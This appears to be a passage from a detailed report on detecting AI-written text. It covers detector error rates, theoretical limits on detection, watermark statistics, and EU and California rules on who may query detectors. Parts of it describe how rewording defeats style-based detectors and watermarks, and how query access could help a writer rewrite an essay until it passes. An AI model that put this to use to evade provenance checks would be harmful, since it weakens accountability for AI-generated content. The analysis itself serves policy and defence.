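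Detectors give different results on human text that AI has reworded. Wang and colleagues cite a benchmark on which, at a false positive rate of 1%, Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT flagged 91% to 94% of text that AI had generated directly but only 15% to 31% of human text that AI had reworded. Pangram, by contrast, flagged most of the polished abstracts in the Notre Dame study. Moving its threshold between 0.4 and 0.6 made little difference, so a university could not avoid flagging those authors by making the setting slightly stricter.

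Some companies now offer more than two labels. Since version 3.0, Pangram has distinguished fully human text from light AI assistance, moderate assistance and full AI generation. According to figures quoted by eesel AI, Pangram 4 labelled only 0.01% of student writing polished with AI as fully AI-generated, down from 0.18%. This is compatible with the 64% to 80% in the Notre Dame study, which counted any score of 0.5 or more as a flag and probably involved heavier rewriting. An author's risk therefore depends on whether the institution reads the label or only the score.

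In Turnitin's tests, Grammarly's spelling and grammar corrections usually did not trigger a flag, but the company expects its detector to flag text from Grammarly's generative features, including paraphrasing. A student who accepts a suggested rewording may not know which kind of feature produced it.

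## Why detection gets harder as generators improve

If a model wrote exactly as people do, no style-based detector could catch its text, even without a humanizer to disguise it afterward. Ordinary AI text in late 2026 is still far from that point. Detectors do fail on new models, but mostly because each new model writes differently from the ones the detectors were trained on.

### A limit on every detector

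In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) proved a limit that applies to any detector. For any set of possible 500-word essays, there is some probability that a person's essay is in the set and some probability that an AI model's essay is. The total variation distance (TV) between human and AI text is the largest gap between these two probabilities for any set. It is 0 if people and the model write every essay with the same probability, and 1 if no essay could come from both.

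The essays that a detector flags are one such set. The detection rate is the probability that the model writes an essay in the set, and the false positive rate is the probability that a person does. The gap between them cannot exceed TV, so

detection rate ≤ false positive rate + TV

If TV is 0.1, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of human essays can catch at most 11% of AI ones. More training data or computing power cannot raise that figure, because it depends on the essays and not on the detector. Adding up the highest possible detection rate over all false positive rates gives a limit on AUROC:

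AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

| TV | Highest possible AUROC | Highest possible detection rate at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.595 | 11% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 51% |
| 0.9 | 0.995 | 91% |

Schnell expresses the same limit as an error rate. If half the essays are AI-made, even the best possible detector, one that knew exactly how likely a human and the AI were to write each essay, would misclassify a share (1 − TV)/2 of them. That is 45% when TV is 0.1.

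The proof is sound, but the assumption that TV shrinks as models improve is weaker. Sadasivan and colleagues offered two experiments in support of it. In one, larger neural networks imitated artificial sequences more closely than smaller ones did. In the other, the researchers compared four sizes of GPT-2 with the kind of web text it had learned to imitate. There are far too many possible texts to estimate a probability for each, so they sorted the vocabulary into five groups and compared sequences of groups. Measured this way, TV shrank as the models got larger.

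Merging thousands of words into five groups can hide differences but not create them, so the true distances could be much larger than those measured. GPT-2 was also trained only to imitate web text, unlike today's chatbots.

### Adding up evidence from longer text

The limit for a single short passage can be misleading, because a detector may have more text to examine. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, pointed out that TV grows as a detector sees more samples from the same source. If human and AI text differ at all, enough independent samples will separate them.

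Two biased coins show how this works. One lands heads 55% of the time and the other 45%, so TV for a single toss is 0.1 and one toss reveals almost nothing. After several hundred tosses it is nearly always clear which coin is in use. For a target AUROC, Chakraborty and colleagues' formula for the number of samples is, up to a constant factor,

n ≈ (1/TV²) × ln(1/(1 − AUROC))

With a TV of 0.1 and a target of 0.95, this gives 100 × 3.0, or about 300 samples. The coins need about 135 tosses, which is the same order of magnitude. Chakraborty and colleagues treat each sentence as a sample. At 20 words a sentence, 135 sentences is 2,700 words and 300 sentences is 6,000 words. Many student essays would therefore be too short.

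An AUROC of 0.95 is also too low to justify accusing anyone. With 135 tosses and a false positive rate of 1%, a detector would identify the "AI" coin only half the time. It would need about 540 tosses to identify it 99% of the time.

The number of sentences needed also depends on how AI text differs from human text. Suppose one in ten of an AI model's sentences contained a phrase that no person ever writes, and the model otherwise wrote like a person. The total variation distance (TV) per sentence would again be 0.1, but 22 independent sentences would be enough for an AUROC of 0.95.

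Chakraborty and colleagues' experiments on text from early models fit the theory. A simple classifier based on word counts reached an AUROC of 0.73 when it judged one passage at a time and 0.97 when it judged two from the same source.

### Why one essay may not supply independent samples

Independent samples must come from the same source, and once that source is fixed, one sample must not help predict the next. Sentences in an essay fail the second condition because they share a topic, a plan and a tone. In an AI essay, they also share a prompt.

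In an extreme case, nine in ten AI essays copy a person's style perfectly throughout, and the tenth is obviously machine-made. TV is then 0.1 at any essay length, because sentences after the first add no information about whether an essay is AI-written. Chakraborty and colleagues allow for milder dependence between sentences by grouping them by topic. Their formula then requires more sentences, and the extra number grows with the size of each group and the strength of the dependence within it. Schnell adds that longer text never makes the best possible detector worse, but its error may not fall to zero.

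Collecting many separate texts helps in the case Chakraborty and colleagues had in mind, a social media account that is either a bot or a person. It helps less with a student, because forty essays by one honest student reflect that student's habits rather than human writing in general. If those habits resemble AI prose, each additional essay reinforces the same mistake. Combining the essays is also unreliable if the student wrote some and a chatbot wrote the others.

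### How far apart human and AI text are now

The same limit means that any detector's measured detection rate minus its false positive rate is a lower bound on the total variation distance (TV) between the human and AI texts in the test.

Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, tested general-purpose AI models as detectors on 36,427 documents from 24 public collections. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Pangram 4.1 each caught 97% of the fully AI-written documents. Gemini wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human documents, and Pangram flagged none. One of the researchers works for Pangram. These results imply that TV between the human and AI documents was at least about 0.97, so the theoretical limit was far from preventing detection.

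The models may have seen some of these public documents in training, but their accuracy on 200 stories that appeared after their training ended was at most 3.4 percentage points lower than on the fiction in the main test. In a smaller test, *Synthetic Sources?* found that Pangram and GPTZero detected all 200 texts by recent models.

The gap is probably this large because chatbots receive more training after they learn to imitate human text. Companies train them to give answers that people rate as helpful and clear, which gives them a recognisable style. Desai and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5 identified the right company for 98% of texts by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models. It did much worse on texts by models from eight other companies, and usually attributed those by Moonshot's Kimi K3 to Claude.

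Further training can remove a style that a model learned in training. *Hitting a Moving Target* (Ren, Raghavan and Garg, 2026) cites a study in which Pangram caught only 3% of the output from models trained further on one author's work. That figure alone does not show whether the text had become nearly human or was just unfamiliar to Pangram.

Progress in AI has improved detection as well as generation. In Desai and colleagues' test, which gave each model the same plain prompt, GPT-4o (2024) correctly judged who wrote the prose 55% of the time, GPT-5.2 (2025) 75%, and Claude Fable 5.2 94%. Hao's warning that asking a chatbot whether AI wrote a text works badly is therefore out of date for the strongest models. They do worse on human text that AI has reworded, which even Fable recognised as AI prose only 81% of the time, though AI had changed very few words in some of those texts.

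### When a new model arrives

A large total variation distance (TV) between human and AI text means a good detector is possible, but the detector in use may not be that good. Nakajima and Mizuno measured the difference between the best possible detector and those in use on their rewritten abstracts, setting each detector to flag 1% of human-written abstracts.

| Training data | Model under test | Rewrites caught |
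|---|---|---|
| Earlier OpenAI models | GPT-5 | 26.6% |
| Earlier Meta models | Meta's Muse-Glimmer | 3.8% |
| Muse-Glimmer | Muse-Glimmer | 97.4% |
| GPT-4 only | GPT-5 and every later OpenAI model | At most 0.6% each |
| Alibaba's Qwen2.5 only | Qwen3.8 | 86% |
| Any one of three GPT-5.6 models | GPT-4 | At most 0.2% |

A detector trained on Muse-Glimmer's rewrites caught nearly all of them, so the rewrites were not close to human writing. The older detector relied on the wrong patterns. The last row shows the same problem in reverse, so a company that trains its detector only on text from new models can lose the ability to recognise text from old ones.

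Such collapses are the exception. Of the 20 models with a predecessor from the same company, 18 were at least 85% detectable from the earlier versions alone. The other two were the models whose vocabulary had changed most. Across all pairs of models, the more their word frequencies differed, the worse detection carried over from one to the other (a rank correlation of −0.85). A university or journal could therefore compare a new model's word frequencies with those of older models to get an early warning that its detector needs checking.

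Pangram 3.3.2 showed no steady decline either. It took most of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites for human but missed only 6.5% of GPT-5's, and across the 23 models its miss rate had no significant relation to release date. *LLMTrace* (2025) found that one of its two detectors did better on newer models, and attributed this to its own training data, which included few of the older ones.

Hao found a similar break in essays on two GRE questions. Detectors trained on essays from any one of several OpenAI models, from GPT-4 to o3-mini, worked well on essays from the others, with AUROCs above 0.8. They did badly on o4-mini and GPT-5, which resembled each other more than they resembled the rest. Training on essays from all the models restored detection.

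Companies can retrain their detectors on a new model's text only after the model is available, which can leave a period of weaker detection. When OpenAI released GPT-5.4 on 5 March 2026, Ren and colleagues found that Pangram labelled only 34% of the abstracts it rewrote as AI-written or AI-assisted, although Pangram was nearly perfect on older models. Detection improved sharply with an update in May. Pangram had reported catching 99.5% of GPT-5.4's text at the time of release, and differences in prompts or text length may explain the disagreement. Any such gap helps people who switch to new models quickly avoid detection.

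Ren and colleagues propose a detector that adapts to the texts it receives. It starts with known human texts and an unlabelled batch that mixes human and AI ones. It then looks for a rule that accepts all the known human texts and as few of the unlabelled ones as possible. AI texts in the batch resemble one another, so the rule can separate them even if they come from a new model. In the researchers' tests, this worked about as well as training on labelled text from the new model. Because it needs a batch, it would suit a conference with thousands of submissions better than a teacher with one suspicious essay.

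### Shortcuts in the training data

Detectors can also fail because they have learned something other than authorship. If the human texts in a training collection happen to tend to have more paragraphs than the AI texts, a classifier can score well by counting paragraphs. Researchers call this shortcut learning.

In *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*, Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues (2026) found classifiers doing this. They trained simple classifiers on 30 measurable features of a text, such as sentence length and the variety of parts of speech. They trained one set on essays, news and fiction, and another on a larger, more varied collection that included Wikipedia and Reddit. They scored the classifiers by F1, which combines the detection rate with the share of flags that are correct and has a maximum of 100.

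One classifier scored 97 on the first collection and 67 on the second. Some of that drop occurred because the second collection is harder, and even classifiers built for it reached only about 80. The influential features also differed. Variety in parts of speech mattered most in the first collection, while paragraph count was one of the two most influential features in the second.

The AI texts that the second detector caught had a median of one paragraph, as did the human texts it wrongly flagged. The human texts it cleared had a median of 17. Such a detector could therefore flag a human essay pasted into a web form that strips out line breaks. Despite an F1 score of about 80, it wrongly flagged 2,753 of the 3,720 human texts in a test sample of 10,000, or 74%.

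These were simple classifiers, and commercial detectors train on far more varied text. Nakajima and Mizuno's human abstracts came from a database that had replaced curly quotation marks and dashes with plain characters, while the AI rewrites kept them. A detector could have learned to tell the two apart by this punctuation, so Nakajima and Mizuno converted every text to the plain form before training.

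The strongest general-purpose models seem to depend less on such clues. Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes cited a date from before 2022 as proof that a text was human. To test whether such dates decided the verdict, Desai and colleagues changed every year in 190 documents to 2026. At most four of Opus 5.5's verdicts changed, no more than when they ran the same prompt twice. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a smaller open model, changed its verdict on who had thought of the ideas from human to AI for 29 documents.

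### Human writing changes too

The total variation distance (TV) between human and AI text also shrinks if people start to write more like AI. This is worse for honest writers than AI text becoming more human-like, because a detector with a fixed threshold then wrongly flags more of them instead of missing more AI text.

Even ordinary changes in human writing cause false positives. Ren and colleagues pretended that chatbots had arrived in 2010 and trained a detector using only human abstracts from that year. It wrongly flagged 14% of human sentences from 2010 and 27% of those from 2020. A widely used method for estimating how much of a collection is AI-written gave 2.3% for 2010 and 15.1% for 2020, although the true share was almost certainly close to zero in both years.

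The detector in this test was small and judged single sentences, so its error rates are weak evidence of how commercial services perform. Ren and colleagues estimated AI use in abstracts from after ChatGPT's release. Pangram's estimates were close to those of their adapting detector, while small detectors trained on 2020 text estimated a much larger increase. A large and varied training set may therefore have protected Pangram from the drift so far.

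Ren and colleagues expect people to pick up AI habits by reading AI text, but they did not measure this because they lacked recent writing that was certain to be human. Researchers can get such writing by paying people to produce it, but it may not resemble other writing, and most university researchers could not afford much of it.

### Why watermarks escape the limit

Watermarking deliberately makes AI text statistically different from human text. Suppose a future model writes exactly as people do, so that TV is 0 and no style-based detector can beat guessing. Adding the watermark from the earlier green-list example makes 40% of the model's words green, compared with 25% in human text. At 200 words, a threshold of z = 4 catches about 79% of marked texts and almost no human ones. For someone with the key, TV is therefore at least about 0.79, and at 400 words it is above 0.99.

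The key also solves the problem that an essay's sentences depend on one another. It colours each new pair of words almost independently of the others, so the evidence adds up as Chakraborty and colleagues' formula requires. Claude's kind of watermark leaves the word probabilities unchanged on average, so a detector without the key gains nothing from it.

The distance a watermark adds depends on how much choice the model has. In the one-round version of SynthID-Text described earlier, the share of chosen words with a score of 1 is 50% plus a quarter of the probability that two random draws from the model give different words. The excess over 50% therefore shrinks quickly as one word becomes the obvious choice.

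| Probabilities of the two possible words | Chosen words with a score of 1 | Length at which half of such texts pass z = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 62.5% | About 260 words |
| 90% and 10% | 54.5% | About 2,000 words |
| 99% and 1% | 50.5% | About 160,000 words |

The published method uses about 30 rounds and needs far fewer words in every row, but predictable text would still need many times more words than free prose. Legal boilerplate, lists of dates and answers to factual questions leave the model little choice of words, as does the computer code discussed earlier. A company using a green list could raise the scores of green words further, but in factual text this could lead the model to pick unlikely words, which are often wrong.

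Short texts have the same problem. A ten-word headline with the green-list mark would score about z = 1.1 on average, and roughly one in seven unmarked headlines would score at least that high by chance.

Style-based detectors also struggle when there are few ways to say something, because people and models then tend to write the same thing. *SnapJudge* (2026) compared detection of mathematical proofs and ordinary prose at a false positive rate of 0.1%. From plain text, Pangram 4 caught 87.1% of the prose by leading models but only 65.6% of their proofs. Given the proofs' LaTeX source, the code used to typeset them, it caught 87.5%. Much of the evidence was evidently in that code, which the finished page doesn't include.

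## Who is allowed to query a detector

Until August 2026, AI companies could decide whether outsiders could test for their marks. Laws in the European Union and California now require them to offer free detectors. The public can use these to check a picture or a recording, but neither law gives them a right to check a pasted paragraph for a watermark.

### The European rules

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI systems to mark their output and make it detectable as AI-made, but does not specify who must be able to run the detector. The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, by Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, covers this in a set of commitments that six independent experts drafted for the EU's AI Office.

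Article 50 applies whether or not a company signs the Code. Signatories can use the Code to demonstrate compliance. The European Commission warns that non-signatories will have to prove that their own measures are adequate, and that different market surveillance authorities will judge them individually. By 18 November 2026, 103 organisations had signed the section for providers, according to the European Commission (2026). They include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI.

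The European Commission's question-and-answer page *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* gives the timetable for the Code of the same name. The Code appeared on 10 June 2026. Systems launched from 2 August had to comply immediately, and those already on the market had until 2 December.

The detector must be free. A company with fewer than a million monthly users may charge a reasonable fee to someone who sends many requests, if the detector is expensive to run. But it must give free and unlimited access to regulators, law enforcement, media, fact-checkers, researchers, educational institutions and civil society organisations.

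If the public may come across the content, the detector must be open to the public. A company can restrict the detector only when few people will see the content and safeguards stop it from spreading further, as with some professional software.

The main exception is free-form text, such as a paragraph pasted into an email. Companies may limit text detectors to "verified expert end-users with a legitimate need" because the results may mislead people. The Code's examples of such users are the same kinds of organisation that get unlimited free access. A PDF or Word file can carry signed metadata as well as a watermark, but free-form text can carry only the watermark. The Code requires a watermark on free-form text longer than 200 tokens, or about 150 English words, but accepts that it will be less reliable at that length than in very long text.

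That restriction must end once more reliable methods have emerged and become standard, but the Code sets no date for this. The AI Office will review the Code at least every two years.

The Code also covers "forensic detection", which includes style-based detectors. Its drafters judged these methods not mature enough to satisfy Article 50, so companies may offer them as an extra and may limit the results to experts. Article 50(2) applies to companies whose systems generate content, not to services that only analyze it, and neither Turnitin nor Pangram appears on the Commission's list of signatories. The commitments on free access, deletion and signed results therefore don't cover the detectors that most teachers use.

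A person with a picture of unknown origin may still have to try several companies' detectors. By 2 February 2027, signatories must make their detectors work together. They can adopt a common interface that sends each query to the right detector, run a joint detector, or add a publicly readable signpost to the content showing which detector to use. A signpost in text would partly defeat the restriction on text detectors, because anyone it directed to Anthropic's detector would know that Claude had probably contributed to the text.

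### Signed results and deleted essays

Under the Code, a person who checks content with a detector can download the result as a digitally signed file. The file must include a timestamp, an identifier for the detector and a hash of the content. A hash is a short string computed from the content, and changing a single character of the content produces a different hash.

A signed detector result that includes a hash of the tested text could help a student whose university relies on a text detector. The student can compute the hash of the essay and compare it with the one in the university's file. If they match, the university tested exactly that text. A mismatch may be innocent, since copying text out of a PDF can change line breaks and punctuation, but it would give the student good grounds to ask for another test. The signature proves what the detector reported, not that the report was right.

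The student also depends on the university having saved the file. Companies must permanently delete submitted content as soon as the check is finished, and may use it only to detect marks. They can keep minimal data, such as traffic logs, for a limited time for security and to prevent abuse. These limits address Vanderbilt's concern about where student work ends up. But if a student appeals months later, a company that has deleted the essay probably can't reconstruct the old result, so the university would have to submit the essay again. The Code makes this possible by requiring any replacement detector to recognise older marks.

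Deletion also makes attackers harder to spot, because a service that keeps no submissions can't easily notice when it receives many versions of one item. Companies must protect a detector if uncontrolled access could weaken their marks, and they must test the marks against removal and copying. The Code recommends rate limits to protect detectors but does not require them. On a plain reading, companies can't apply such limits to universities or newsrooms, which must have access with unrestricted volume. An attacker inside an approved organisation could therefore send far more queries than a member of the public.

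Companies must also measure their detectors' error rates on content of different lengths and kinds. The Code does not expressly require them to publish the figures, so a student may have no way to learn how often a text detector is wrong about essays like theirs.

### California's free tool

California passed its law in 2024, before work on the EU Code began. The chairs of the group that wrote the Code's marking rules said the law played "an instrumental role" in helping them define and negotiate those rules, according to the California State Senate's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1*.

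The *California AI Transparency Act* (2024), or SB 942, was due to start in January 2026, but AB 853 postponed it to 2 August 2026, the date the EU's marking duty began. Then on 30 September the governor signed SB 1000, which rewrote much of the act and took effect immediately.

The act requires a free, public tool that tells a user whether a company's AI system created or altered an image, video or audio recording. The law firm Morgan Lewis says in *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) that the requirements don't apply to AI-generated text. A company can therefore keep its text detector closed to the public in California.

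SB 1000 also changed when companies may restrict the public tool. The original act allowed reasonable limits only against demonstrable risks to the security or integrity of the company's AI system. It was debatable whether this covered someone who used the tool to strip a mark from a picture, since that attacks the mark and not the AI system. The new text also allows limits that prevent "misuse of the tool for malicious purposes" (CalMatters, 2026), which is a much clearer basis for capping queries.

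It is less clear whether a company may verify its users' identities, as Pang and colleagues recommend. California forbids companies from requiring more personal information for access than is strictly necessary to comply with the act. A company could argue that identity checks are a reasonable limit on misuse, but limiting queries by other means would be safer.

The old version also barred companies from keeping submitted content longer than necessary. SB 1000 replaced that rule with limits on what they may do with personal information from the user or the content, so a photograph of a recognisable person would still have some protection, but a picture of an empty street might have none. California does not require signed results.

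Two other changes affect how people use the tool:

- Companies can send users to another organisation's tool if it meets the act's requirements and can read their marks. This matters more now that SB 1000 has extended the act from systems with over a million monthly users to any publicly accessible system, which brings in developers who could not easily build a detector.
- The tool no longer has to report minor changes such as cropping, resizing, colour correction and file conversion, and the hidden mark must now record whether the system created or altered the content. A photographer who used AI to retouch a real picture could point to that record, if the mark survived.

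From 1 January 2027, AB 853 requires large online platforms to check the content they distribute for standard provenance data, such as signed metadata, and show users what they find. People would then see some results without querying a detector. Another new law prohibits deleting a digital watermark, according to the Governor of California's *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026). That law is probably AB 2713, a bill that Morgan Lewis described in August as requiring platforms to display provenance data and preserve its integrity.

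A person who is refused access to a company's detector cannot sue under the act. Only the attorney general, city attorneys and county counsel can enforce it, and the penalty is $5,000 per violation for each day the violation continues.

### What the companies offer

Google announced in July that it would sign the EU Code (Massin, 2026, *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*). Its SynthID Detector opened to everyone on 7 October, after more than a year in which only selected testers could use it (Simons, 2026, *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*). It detects SynthID marks in content from Google, OpenAI, NVIDIA and the South Korean company Kakao, with Apple to follow. It does not accept text, although Google has watermarked text from its Gemini models.

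In mid-2026, Google had no public interface for other software to query its SynthID detector, partly to avoid helping people bypass the watermark, according to Tech Newsday's *Google scales AI detection efforts with AI watermarking tech SynthID*. Google planned a controlled interface for trusted partners. California law requires a way for users to run the tool without visiting the company's website, so Google may be relying on the checks built into its Chrome browser or on the law's allowance for reasonable limits.

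The public detector also bars bulk queries. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* that Google deletes uploads once it returns a result but keeps a "media signature" for 24 hours. Such a signature could reveal that someone was uploading many versions of one picture, even after Google had deleted the picture.

OpenAI has a public page for checking images and audio, but is giving researchers access to its text detector first. Its *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) describes text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations, and notes that views on its responsible use are still developing. According to Abu-Fadel's *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users* (2026), OpenAI marks text only for eligible ChatGPT and Codex users in the EU, though businesses that build on its models can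 opt in anywhere. An essay that a student generated with ChatGPT in London, outside the EU, would therefore normally have no watermark to detect.

Anthropic marks Claude's text worldwide. Anyone can use its free checker for signed files, but its text detector is in private preview, and eligible organisations have to apply for access. Anthropic also admits some businesses that need to check their own Claude output to comply with the AI Act. It lists educational organisations as eligible without mentioning a region, but limits civil society groups to those in the EU. An Australian university might therefore get access when an Australian student advice charity would not. Anthropic plans to widen access over time.

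| Regime | Who may ask | What the answer shows | What the company may keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code: images, audio, video and files | Anyone, if the public may see the content | Whether the company's mark is present, and whether it is metadata or a watermark | Minimal data such as traffic logs, for a limited time |
| EU Code: free-form text | Verified experts only, if the company chooses | Whether the company's watermark is present | Minimal data such as traffic logs, for a limited time |
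| California: images, audio and video | Anyone, with reasonable limits against misuse | Whether the company's system created or altered the content, and any data about that system | Personal information only where strictly necessary |
| Google's SynthID Detector | Anyone, but no bulk queries | Whether it finds a SynthID mark from Google or a partner | A media signature for 24 hours |
| OpenAI's text detector | Researchers first | Whether the textGrain watermark is present | As under the EU Code |
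| Claude's text watermark detection | Approved organisations and some businesses | Whether Claude's watermark is present | As under the EU Code |

### The case for closed text detectors

Companies restrict text detectors partly to protect the watermark. This is a good reason to withhold scores, especially word-level ones, which greatly help forgers. It is a weaker reason to withhold a plain verdict, because people can remove most text watermarks by rewriting the text, without using a detector.

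The risk that people will misread results is a better argument for restricting access. According to *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026), textGrain catches about 80% of 200-token passages at a target false positive rate of 1%. Suppose people check 10,000 such passages, of which 200 carry the mark. The detector would correctly flag 160 and wrongly flag 98, so 62% of the flags would be right. If the writers had changed a quarter of the words, it would correctly flag only 34 at the same threshold, and 26% of the flags would be right. Longer texts and stricter thresholds would give better results, but many people would paste in a single paragraph and treat the result as proof.

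A negative result is just as easy to misread. Someone could lightly reword ChatGPT's answer and show a teacher the negative result as evidence of honesty, although the detector would miss 83% of passages edited to that degree.

Privacy is another argument for restricting access, since an open text detector would let employers, landlords and strangers test anyone's letters. A job applicant who had Claude translate a cover letter could lose an interview because of a mark that shows only that Claude processed the wording, and might never learn why.

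When companies close their watermark detectors to the public, people still test each other's writing, using free style-based detection websites instead. The companies can calculate a watermark detector's false positive rate, at least in principle, but nobody can derive the error rates of the style-based tests in advance.

### When only the accuser can run the test

The EU's exception favours the accuser. A university that suspects a student can apply for access to a text detector because it is an educational organisation. The student has a legitimate need but is not an expert, and the Code's examples do not include accused individuals. Newby's parents could run their son's essay through two other detectors, and the judge criticised Adelphi for ignoring the results. If they had needed a restricted watermark detector, they would have had no results to submit.

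*AI Is Watermarking Its Own Words*, by the American law firm ArentFox Schiff, notes that only the company with the key can run its test, and that nobody can independently confirm the result. Another company's detector can't confirm it either, because it looks for a different mark. Approved researchers can test the detectors under the Code, which should eventually show how reliable they are in general but won't tell a student whether a particular result was a mistake.

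Access to a detector would help a student least in proving innocence. Suppose a panel thinks a student and ChatGPT are equally likely to have written a 200-token passage. At OpenAI's detection rates, a clean result would lower the probability of ChatGPT's involvement from 50% to 17% if the student would have left ChatGPT's text unedited, but only to 46% if the student would have changed a quarter of its words. It would not rule out other companies' models.

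Access would help a student more in contesting a positive result. The student could test each draft to find when the mark appeared, perhaps after a co-author or a translation program reworded the text. They could also test work they wrote before any company used watermarks. A positive result there would be strong evidence that the detector makes mistakes on their writing, and several would give them a good case against the calculated false positive rate.

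Opening text detectors to everyone would give accused writers this chance, but it would also lead to more misreadings and more casual surveillance. Companies could instead accept requests only from people who can show that they face an accusation, limit each person to a few dozen texts, and return only verdicts. An attacker could still use those queries to rewrite a single essay until it passed, but such attackers usually succeed without a detector. The Code permits companies to restrict text detectors but does not require it, so the law would not need to change.

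A university with access to a detector could rerun the test with the student present, without waiting for the companies to act. It could test the submitted essay and any drafts or earlier work the student chooses, then give the student the signed results. A student at a university without access could ask a researcher or journalist who has it, but would have to find one willing to help before the hearing.
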